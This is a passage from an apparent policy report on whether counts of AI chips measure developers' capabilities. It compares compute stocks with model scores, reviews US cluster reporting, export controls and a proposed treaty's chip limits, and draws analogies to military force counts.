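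The study's most important limitation for judging hardware counts is that it measures the compute used to train each model, not the hardware its developer held. A strong link between training compute and quality at the frontier implies that a developer needs a lot of hardware to lead, but having that hardware does not guarantee a lead, since the developer may use its chips for inference, failed experiments or a model like Behemoth.

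Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early that reasoning models could separate capability from the scale of pre-training. He also expected many more companies to produce frontier models once progress no longer required a giant training run. If that happened, a compute inventory designed to find a few very large developers would miss some of the new ones.

### Chips and researchers

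A hardware count leaves out the people who decide how to use it. How much this matters depends on whether good researchers can make up for missing chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one developer in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If developers can easily replace people with chips, they should have responded by using much more compute per person. The estimate comes from the equation:

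ln(K ÷ H) = σ ln(w ÷ r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is average pay and r is the price of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily a developer can replace one input with the other. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At zero, a developer needs them in fixed proportions.

In the baseline model σ was 2.58, so a 10 per cent rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with about 28 per cent more compute per employee. The second model assumes that researchers have to test ideas at close to the scale of the best current models. It therefore divides research compute by the compute of a frontier training run, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments a developer could run. In this model σ was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

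These results have opposite implications for a hardware count, which ignores staff. Suppose two developers do equally good research with the same number of chips and researchers, and one of them then loses half its chips. If σ is 2.58 and the two inputs carry equal weight, that developer could keep up by hiring about 62 per cent more researchers of the same quality. A hardware count would then rank it far too low, whereas a research budget that included salaries would reflect the new staff. If σ is zero, no amount of hiring would help. Research output would depend on whichever input was scarcer, so a hardware count would be a good guide only when chips were the scarcer input.

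Under the second model, a fixed threshold in H100e would correspond to less research capacity as frontier training runs grow, even if the developer's chips and staff stayed the same. A stock that can support ten near-frontier experiments a year would support only one if frontier training runs became ten times as large.

The evidence is too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments used more compute than final training runs. The assumption weakens the second model most because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it effectively fixes the number of frontier experiments in advance. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff. The baseline result is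 sensitive to how they measure prices, and one variant gives 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements. Using only data since 2020 gives 1.49, but the margin of error extends below 1.

If AI systems did research themselves, a hardware count would include part of a developer's research staff. But software that let each automated researcher run on less compute would increase their number without adding a chip. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a developer whose inference chips run automated researchers alongside a fixed human workforce. In 49 per cent of the simulations, AI progress accelerated with no growth in hardware or human staff. The model leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could slow such an acceleration. Published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of ten, so nobody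 knows how quickly a given stock of chips is becoming more capable.

### Five developers compared

A direct test would compare developers' compute stocks with the models they later built. The table lists each developer's compute in December 2025 and its best ECI score by June 2026. The gap between the two dates allows time for the hardware to affect the models.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e) | Cloud compute spending, 2025 | Best model by June 2026 | ECI |
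|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | $16.3 billion | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | No comparable figure | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | $6.8 billion | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 |
| Meta | 996,000 | No comparable figure | Muse Spark | 154.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | No comparable figure | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 |

The two orders are the same except that Anthropic is ahead of DeepMind on the index but behind it in compute. Their rank correlation is 0.9, on a scale from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones.

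With five developers, even such a close match is weak evidence. Five developers can be ranked in 120 ways. If hardware were unrelated to quality, each ranking would be equally likely, and five of them (4.2 per cent) would give a correlation of 0.9 or more. That just passes the usual one-sided test, which accepts a result if chance would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. The next possible value, 0.8, fails because eight rankings (6.7 per cent) give a correlation at least that high. A good but imperfect measure could therefore easily fail the test.

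Small errors would also change the result. GPT-5.5 Pro leads Claude Fable 5 by 0.3 points, but the margins of error span more than ten points. If Anthropic's model were actually better, the correlation would drop to 0.7, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 12 per cent of the time. If DeepMind had slightly less compute than Anthropic, which is possible given the uncertainty about how Google divides its chips, the correlation would rise to 1.

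Hardware may separate the largest developers from the smallest of the five, but it does little to explain the differences among the top three. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's hardware stock roughly quadrupled each year in 2024 and 2025, so if hardware had caused all of the improvement, each doubling would have added about 7 points. That figure is too high, since methods improved too. Even at that rate, SpaceXAI would have been about 10 points behind OpenAI, close to the actual gap of 12. But DeepMind would have been only 1 point behind, and it was 6 behind, while Anthropic would have been 4 behind, and it was almost level.

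User ratings give a different result. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Among these four developers, the rank correlation between compute and rating is −0.8. The ratings are too close for this to be good evidence that more hardware makes models worse. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters would prefer its model about 53 per cent of the time. Still, hardware could not have predicted the users' ranking.

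Even a strong correlation between hardware and model quality would not show which causes the other. Some of the correlation must arise because developers with good models earn more and can rent more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that the company was moving aggressively to secure more compute. By the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

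Meta is a better test of whether hardware precedes capability. In late 2025 it had large numbers of accelerators, but its models still trailed the leading ones. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored within a point of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A regulator in December could have seen from Meta's hardware, but not from the quality of its existing models, that the company could soon have a much better model. Meta had also spent heavily on hiring researchers in 2025, so the hardware may not fully explain the improvement.

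The same comparison is barely possible for spending, because comparable compute bills are available for only two of the five developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI ranks first on both spending and hardware, as it does on the index. It spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic and had about 1.5 times the compute, but their best models were nearly equal, so hardware exaggerated OpenAI's lead less than spending did. Two developers are too few to show which measure is better in general. The closest thing to a direct comparison is Epoch AI's pair of estimates for OpenAI, one from power and one from spending, but these test whether spending and hardware agree, not which of them predicts capability.

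All these scores date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have since scored well above them. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists 173 as the highest score of any model and ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro 38th, down from third when Google released it. An updated comparison would need newer estimates of the developers' hardware as well as newer scores.

### Chinese developers with much less hardware

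Several Chinese developers have built models close to the frontier with far less hardware than the leading American companies. The table shows four of their models on the same index. The last column is each model's gap to GPT-5.5 Pro divided by the frontier's growth of 14 points a year.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.2 | 7 |
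| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 149.7 | 10 |

Comparing release dates gives a similar answer. Qwen3.7-Max scored about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released six months earlier.

The gap in resources is much wider. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai's reported compute costs of $190 million would rent about 11,000 H100 equivalents for a year at $2 an hour each, or 22,000 if the figure covers only six months. SpaceXAI had 615,000 at the end of 2025, nearly 30 times the larger estimate, but its best model by June 2026 scored almost four points lower than Z.ai's. Z.ai may have added hardware in 2026, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. Even so, a regulator who relied on hardware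 counts would not have expected the two models to score so similarly.

Published methods explain part of this. A developer who follows the leaders can read which techniques worked and skip many of the experiments that failed. The shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured would roughly halve the compute needed for a given score in seven months. That saving is useful, but small compared with the 20-fold to 45-fold difference in research compute between OpenAI and Z.ai. Z.ai and MiniMax also used most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, so they still had to run experiments of their own.

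Distillation may explain more. A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers benefits from computation done on another company's chips, which an inventory of its own chips would not show. Mertens and his co-authors include such "teacher models" among the possible sources of a developer's advantage, but their regression cannot separate the effect of teacher models from that of better data or better engineering. Followers may also score higher on benchmarks than their models' capability warrants if they train with well-known tests in mind.

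Both explanations apply mainly to catching up. Copying a stronger model's answers is unlikely, by itself, to produce a model better than the original. None of the four Chinese models had the highest score when it appeared, and the two developers with the highest scores in June 2026 were among the three with the most compute. This fits the distinction Mertens and his co-authors draw between reaching the frontier, which takes enormous amounts of compute, and reproducing its results soon afterwards, which takes much less.

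Including the four Chinese developers also strengthens the evidence that hardware is related to quality. Each of them probably had less compute than SpaceXAI, because all Chinese companies together owned only just over 5 per cent of the world's total. If so, the rank correlation across all nine developers would be between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on how the four compared with one another. Even the lowest value would be significant at the 5 per cent level, which requires 0.60 for nine developers. Hardware therefore seems to have some relation to quality, although differences in hardware greatly exaggerate the differences in quality.

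The nine are not a fair sample, however, because all of them are known for building good models. A proper test would include companies with plenty of hardware and weaker models. Epoch AI suggests that the in-house AI teams at Microsoft and Amazon may have a lot of compute, but it has no good estimate for either. Distillation also complicates the comparison, because a follower's score partly reflects the leader's hardware.

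Hardware is a much better guide to the scale at which a developer can run its models than to how good those models are. OpenAI used roughly half its compute to serve about a billion people in 2025. Anthropic's inference bill was a few hundred times Z.ai's, even though Z.ai's best model was only about seven months behind the frontier the following June. A hardware count would have underestimated that model but correctly indicated that Z.ai could run far fewer copies than Anthropic. However, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, so other companies can run the model on their own accelerators, and the number of copies in use does not depend on how many chips Z.ai has.

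## Hardware counts in law and treaty proposals

Governments have counted AI hardware to find the largest computing clusters and to limit how many chips other countries can buy. The United States began with clusters in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large one to report its location and total computing power to the Department of Commerce. The order (Federal Register, 2023) did not require a breakdown by chip type or the names of the developers using the chips, so the reports would have formed only a partial compute inventory.

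### Clusters above 10^20 operations per second

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be in one data centre and share a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At its maximum rate, such a cluster would take less than 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model.

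Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the order did not specify the precision of the operations. An H100 performs half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, so a cluster needs twice as many chips to reach the reporting threshold if 16-bit operations are counted.

| Operations counted | H100s needed | GB300s needed |
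|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 101,000 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 50,500 | 20,000 |
| 4-bit | Not supported | 6,700 |

Meta's training cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been almost twice the threshold at 8 bits and just below it at 16.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed detailed reporting rules (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal specified the dense rate, which ignores any gain from skipping zeros, but still did not choose between 8 and 16 bits. It raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, so neighbouring buildings with fast enough links could count as one cluster.

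Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any cluster above the threshold, including those they planned to acquire in the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions and given companies 30 days to answer. A company that fell below the threshold would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. The advance notice of planned acquisitions would have been the most useful part for a regulator interested in what a developer could build next.

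Nobody found out how well the system would have worked, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. The bureau had collected some of the information through a mandatory survey of developers a year earlier, but the answers are confidential by law.

Even if the rule had survived, it would have measured a developer's total hardware poorly, because the threshold applied to each cluster separately. A company with twenty unconnected sites of 49,000 H100s each would have had nearly a million chips and, at 8 bits, no reportable cluster. The reporting duty also fell on whoever possessed the cluster, so reports covering the hardware used by OpenAI and Anthropic might mainly have named their cloud suppliers. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. At 8 bits, it equalled 13 per cent of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2024 and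 3 per cent a year later.

### Chips designed around the rule

American export rules deal with the problem of precision by using total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = R × L

Here R is the chip's peak dense rate in trillions of operations per second, and L is the bit length of each operation. If a chip supports several formats, the rules use the one that gives the highest result. An H100 has a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, at 8 bits. At 16 bits, the rate is half as high and the bit length is double, so the TPP is the same. For newer chips, the TPP can still depend on the format. A GB300, for example, has a TPP of 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits.

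The first version of these controls, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips whose operation rate multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and whose links to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, was just over the first limit and exactly at the second. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but slower links. It later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800.

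| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Unrestricted | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | Unrestricted | Restricted |

In October 2023, the government removed link speed from the rule's test, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area, because a maker could otherwise have replaced one large chip with several small ones that each stayed below 4,800.

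Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a lower tier of restrictions began for a chip of its size. The H20's strength was memory bandwidth, which the rule did not measure. In April 2025 the government began to require a licence for the H20 as well. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) counts more than a million accelerators made specifically for China that stayed just within the limits then in force.

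Good engineers could also work around the limit on link speed, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on H800s. Each revision closed one gap but left chipmakers free to improve whatever the new test didn't measure.

A compute inventory is less exposed to this kind of redesign. The export rule exempted any chip below a limit, whereas an inventory that adds up arithmetic speeds would have counted an A800 the same as an A100. But if a law required developers to report only chips above a set performance, chipmakers would have a reason to sell large numbers of chips just below it. The reporting cutoff should therefore be much lower than the performance of any chip a frontier developer would want.

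### Country quotas

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration used TPP to limit how much hardware countries could buy. Its AI diffusion rule exempted the United States and 18 close allies from most restrictions and barred sales to China, Russia and about twenty other countries. Every other country received an import quota of 790 million TPP, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, almost as many as a single cluster needed to be reportable under the 2023 order, measured at 8 bits. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, energy and technology security, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

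The quota counted only part of the hardware in a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the count began with exports on 1 January 2025, and that companies meeting strict security requirements would get their own allocations, separate from the country's. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, each such company could import up to 320,000 H100s or their equivalent, more than six times the standard country quota. Small purchases did not count toward the quota either. TrendForce, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives the limit for these as 1,699 H100 equivalents per buyer. Thirty buyers at that limit could together have bought more than the country's quota.

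The quota was set in TPP, so it did not depend on which chips a country chose. A country could have used its 790 million TPP on 49,900 H100s or about 13,200 GB300s. But the quota was meant to last through 2027. If the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, a fixed quota's share of that stock would fall to about 1/36 of its starting value after three years.

The Commerce Department announced on 12 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on export controls*. Most of the requirements were due to take effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that the bureau told its officials not to enforce them and promised a replacement. The government withdrew this count, as it had cluster reporting, before there was any evidence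 from it of how well it worked.

### The 2026 cap on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) limits volume differently, by capping the total TPP of each product exported to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States since launch. Officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips do not. The test now includes memory bandwidth, the property that made the H20 valuable.

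*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, estimates that US export rules would allow sales of up to about 890,000 H200 chips to China. If each chip is counted as one H100 equivalent, that is about three-quarters of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025. IAPS concludes that exports on this scale would seriously boost Chinese frontier AI. Actual sales depend on how many licences the US Bureau of Industry and Security approves.

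The 50 per cent cap is based on sales of one product and leaves out the Blackwell chips that American developers also use, so it does not keep China to half of America's compute. It also sets no limit for individual developers, so a single Chinese company could in principle buy the whole amount.

The rule is more useful as a model for checking what a chip can do. The exporter must report each product's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, link speed and peak power, and explain any change in the specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale must then test every shipment, though it may test a sample of its own choosing. A regulator compiling inventories could use the same results to weight each chip type without relying on the manufacturer's specifications.

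### Registers and customer checks

Some researchers have proposed tracking each chip instead of asking developers for totals. Sastry, Heim and colleagues discuss an international registry to which makers and resellers would report every transfer. If each chip had a unique identifier, the registry could show who held it at any time. If a developer then left a purchased chip out of its inventory, the inventory would not match the seller's report.

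A registry of transfers would record who holds the chips, but not which developers rent them. Cloud companies have that information. The 2023 order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

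These checks applied only to foreign customers, so they would not have filled in the missing column of an inventory of American developers. They would have recorded the customer and the training run, but not necessarily how many accelerators the customer had under contract. A law meant to measure developers would have to require cloud companies to report the chips reserved for each large customer. It would also need a common identifier for each customer. Otherwise, a developer that rented 30,000 chips from each of three suppliers would appear as three medium-sized customers.

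### A treaty threshold of 16 chips

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

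According to the notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, governments would place any set of connected chips larger than 16 H100 equivalents in monitored facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

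The number 16 comes from the time a training run would take. At 8 bits and half their peak rate, 16 H100s perform:

16 × 1,979 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second

At that rate, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could therefore carry out a run that needs approval under the treaty, but a prohibited one would be impractical. According to the notes, few hobbyists would be affected, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025.

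The calculation depends on the type of chip. Six GB300s count as about 15 H100 equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic, which would put them below the limit. A developer who could train a model on them with 4-bit arithmetic at half the peak rate would reach 10^24 FLOP in about eight and a half months. A definition based on each chip's fastest format would account for the faster 4-bit arithmetic, but it would make the limit stricter for work that needs more precision.

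Another weakness is that the limit of 16 chips is based on training thresholds that are themselves guesses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and that better algorithms and data allow the same amount of computation to achieve more each year. To address this, they propose banning research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. The chip limit therefore depends on a second ban, which would be much harder to verify because research does not require a large building full of hardware.

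The treaty's proponents doubt that governments could enforce the limit. They think sites with 100,000 H100 equivalents are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure whether authorities could find sites with 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. They nevertheless consider lowering the limit to eight. They also describe a staged version in which countries would declare sites above 100,000 within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty, though this could give a country time to hide smaller sites.

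Much of this difficulty comes from the treaty's aim. A ban fails if one group evades it, so enforcers have to search for very small clusters. A regulator who wants to know which companies are at the frontier can ignore clusters that small, because sixteen H100 equivalents are about one hundred-thousandth of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

### Checking a count

An inspector can test a declared inventory by visiting the site and checking the serial numbers of a random sample of the listed chips. If 1 per cent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time. But an inspector who visits only declared sites cannot find chips kept elsewhere.

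Sales records can help verify these declarations. If every holder reports its chips, the total should match what the makers have sold, minus the chips that owners have retired. Deployment lag complicates the comparison, because between 4 and 8 million of the H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running. If developers declared only working chips, the resulting gap would be at least twice OpenAI's entire compute and would hide any deliberate omission. Developers should therefore declare chips on delivery and record separately whether they are running.

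Electrical power is an easier but less precise check. A 100-megawatt site could contain about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal 121,000 H100s. A developer that declared 30,000 H100 equivalents there would have to explain the difference, while a declaration of 80,000 would be plausible. Power is little help in finding the smallest clusters, because sixteen H100s and their supporting equipment need only about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as three home chargers for electric cars.

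Chips could also report their own location. In one approach, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could confirm the country or region, but not the building. The method depends on security features that owners cannot easily disable. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, so they propose gathering chips in monitored facilities instead.

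All of these checks impose some burden. In a 2024 Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that cluster and model reporting would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. With fifteen companies, the most the bureau expected, that is about 333 hours each, a trivial amount of work for a firm that spends billions on chips. Such official estimates can be too low, however. For the 2026 export rule, the bureau expected 100 additional licence applications a year to add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each, although every application requires evidence about American supply, foreign customers and physical security.

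Secrecy may be the bigger problem. Competitors could use a list of sites, chip types and delivery dates to work out when a developer plans to train its next model, and a saboteur could use it to find out where. BIS described the information it wanted as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act, the law behind the reporting duty, generally bars the government from publishing such answers. That protects the companies, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the reported figures are right or whether the threshold identifies the developers that matter.

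### From the chips to their use

Even a verified count does not show what a developer is using its hardware for. Larkfield's move of 140,000 chips from research to inference would not have changed its inventory or the results of any inspection or location check. Even its cloud supplier might not have known, since a customer that runs its own software can switch workloads under the same contract.

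The MIRI proposal therefore treats the count as a preliminary step. Once chips are in known facilities, Scher and colleagues would have monitors first determine whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. The treaty notes also suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because mixed sites make these checks harder, but acknowledge that the separation may not be worth the inconvenience. This monitoring would give a regulator far more information than an inventory, but would also bring inspectors much closer to a developer's trade secrets. Even inspectors would find reinforcement learning difficult to classify, because it mixes inference with training.

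## Counts of weapons and nuclear material

Long before anyone tried to count AI chips, armies and nuclear inspectors had to decide which items to include, how to compare different kinds and how to check figures that a rival supplied. Analysts of military strength can also compare spending with an itemised count, because most countries have both a defence budget and an arsenal.

### Budgets and arsenals

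The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes widely used figures on military spending. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, used them to compare military spending with economic growth in the 20 biggest-spending countries between 1990 and 2022, and found a correlation of 0.75. A rising budget may therefore mainly show that a country is getting richer.

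A budget total also doesn't show what the money bought. It combines soldiers' pay with spending on tanks, and a dollar hires more soldiers where wages are low, just as it buys more compute for Google than for a developer that rents its chips. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2024) warn that gaps and measurement error in military spending data could undermine findings scholars have based on them. They combine many sources in a statistical model that estimates the missing values and the size of the errors.

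SIPRI measures arms transfers by giving each type of weapon a fixed value, based on what similar weapons cost to produce rather than the price the buyer paid. Fifty new fighter jets therefore count the same whether they are given or sold, while second-hand jets count for less. This avoids the discounts that make spending hard to compare, but it measures deliveries rather than the weapons a country holds.

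*Distribution of Military Capabilities (rDMC) Dataset* (Gannon, 2021) catalogues over 18,000 types of equipment held by 173 countries from 1970 to 2014, using a yearly survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Gannon's later article, *Planes, Trains, and Armored Mobiles* (2023), presents each country's weapons at several levels of aggregation, so a researcher can add up all aircraft or only one kind. A compute inventory would likewise let a researcher add up all chips or only one kind, which a published total in H100e does not allow.

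Raw counts favour countries with many old weapons. Vision of Humanity's *New methodology ranks military might* reports that Iran and North Korea fall considerably in the rankings once analysts account for the age and technology of the two countries' large air fleets. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an index that adjusts for this by multiplying the number of each weapon by a weight for its type and generation. Its designers stress that they are measuring stocks, which usually last a long time. A two-year-old list of a country's tanks is still a fair guide to its army, but chip stocks change much faster. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had less than a quarter of the compute it had a year later.

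### Armoured division equivalents

The US Army developed its own weighted count in the early 1970s, according to the Dupuy Institute's *How Does the U.S. Army Calculate Combat Power?* (2017). The method expresses any ground unit as a fraction of a standard American armoured division:

A = (n₁e₁u₁ + n₂e₂u₂ + … + nₖeₖuₖ) ÷ D

Here A is the unit's strength in armoured division equivalents (ADEs) and nᵢ is the number of weapons of type i. The index eᵢ compares that weapon with a reference weapon of the same kind, and uᵢ is the weight for its whole category. D is the standard division's score, which was 130,458 with the weights the Army published in 1979.

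Suppose a division has 150 M60A3 tanks and 150 M1s. The reference tank, the older M60A1, has an index of 1.00. The M60A3 has an index of 1.11 and the M1 has 1.31, so the 300 tanks count as 363 M60A1s. Tanks have a category weight of 94 for defence in Europe, which gives 34,122 points. If the division's other weapons add 88,183, its total is 122,305, or 0.94 ADEs.

The compute stock is also a weighted sum, but with one layer of weights instead of two. Army analysts derived each weapon's index from its firepower, mobility and ability to survive attack, and set the category weights by pooling the opinions of military experts. Converting chips to H100e doesn't require expert opinion because the unit measures only arithmetic. A regulator who also wanted to include memory bandwidth would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to arithmetic, just as the Army had to decide how many rifles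 are worth one tank.

In both sums, the thousandth item also counts as much as the first. Under the Army's weights, 1,388 M60A1 tanks with no infantry, artillery or fuel trucks would equal a complete armoured division. A chip total has the same fault when it fully counts accelerators that lack the fast links they need to work together.

The Soviet Union had its own method, which also combined the number of weapons with their quality. The CIA (1977) converted the Soviet ratings into the American unit.

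| Division | US method (ADEs) | Soviet method, converted (ADEs) |
|---|---|---|
| US armoured | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| US mechanised | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Soviet tank | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Soviet motorised rifle | 0.70 | 0.87 |

A hundred Soviet tank divisions would have counted as 64 American ones by one method and 85 by the other, although neither side disputed how many tanks they had. A Soviet military article that the CIA (1976) translated explains why comparisons like this need weights. In its example, one force has twice as many tanks and mortars as the other, but the other has three times as much heavy artillery and 2.4 times as many anti-tank missiles. The article concludes that nobody can tell which force is stronger without further calculation.

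The choice of measure mattered for the central question of the Cold War in Europe, whether NATO could hold off the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. These figures are from the late 1980s.

| Measure | Warsaw Pact | NATO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers, all Europe | 42,000 | 18,350 | 2.3 |
| Tanks, all Europe | 52,000 | 24,250 | 2.1 |
| Divisions available for central Europe | 121 | 72 | 1.7 |
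| The same divisions in ADEs | 75 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Divisions already in or near the likely battle area | 40 | 42 | 0.95 |

Weighting reduced the Pact's lead because NATO's divisions were larger and generally had better weapons. It also changed the apparent importance of individual allies. France's 15 divisions were about a fifth of NATO's total but only 8 per cent of its strength in ADEs.

Location and readiness mattered more than the weights. Most of the Warsaw Pact's divisions would have had to travel from the Soviet Union, and only 52 of the 121 were ready for combat in peacetime. Estimates of how long the rest would need to get ready ranged from just over two weeks to four months. Recording whether chips are on order, delivered or running addresses a similar problem in compute inventories.

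No war tested what the ADE predicted. The score did not count training or supply, and NATO devoted a larger share of its resources to supply than the Pact did. Analysts could use it to compare forces before a war and to see how much an assumption mattered, but not to forecast who would win.

### Material strength and victory

In *Military Power* (2004), the military analyst Stephen Biddle asked how far material strength explains the outcome of battles. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he sorted earlier theories into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, which is how an army uses its troops and weapons. Biddle thought this whole literature had a weak empirical basis. He reported that the usual measures of material strength predicted the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss.

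Biddle closely studied three campaigns. In March 1918 the German army broke through British lines on the Somme, after years in which both sides had failed to achieve a breakthrough despite using huge quantities of artillery. In July 1944 British forces attacked near Caen with heavy air support and far more tanks than the defenders, but failed to break through a deep German defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition defeated Iraq with very few losses. Biddle also ran statistical tests and simulated a tank battle from the Gulf War, changing the Iraqis' tactics and the Americans' equipment to see which mattered.

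He concluded that armies survive modern firepower by using cover, dispersing, and coordinating small units and different weapons. If both armies can do this, the one with greater numbers may win, but an army that cannot may lose its tanks before it can use them.

Reviewers accept much of this. Kugler, in a review also titled *Military Power* (2005), calls the book worthy and reads its theory as saying that force employment matters as much as the forces' size and technological sophistication. On that reading, a count of weapons is still informative. The Dupuy Institute questions whether the three categories cover all the possibilities. Its founder, Trevor Dupuy, had built models that combined numbers, weapons, terrain and troop quality.

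Hardware seems to predict the quality of AI models in much the same way, as DeepSeek's success and Meta's unreleased Behemoth suggest. But an AI regulator can check its estimates more easily than a military planner can, because armies seldom show how well they use their weapons, while developers release new models every few months that outsiders can test. If a developer repeatedly does better than expected from its chip count, the regulator can correct for it.

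### Launchers and warheads

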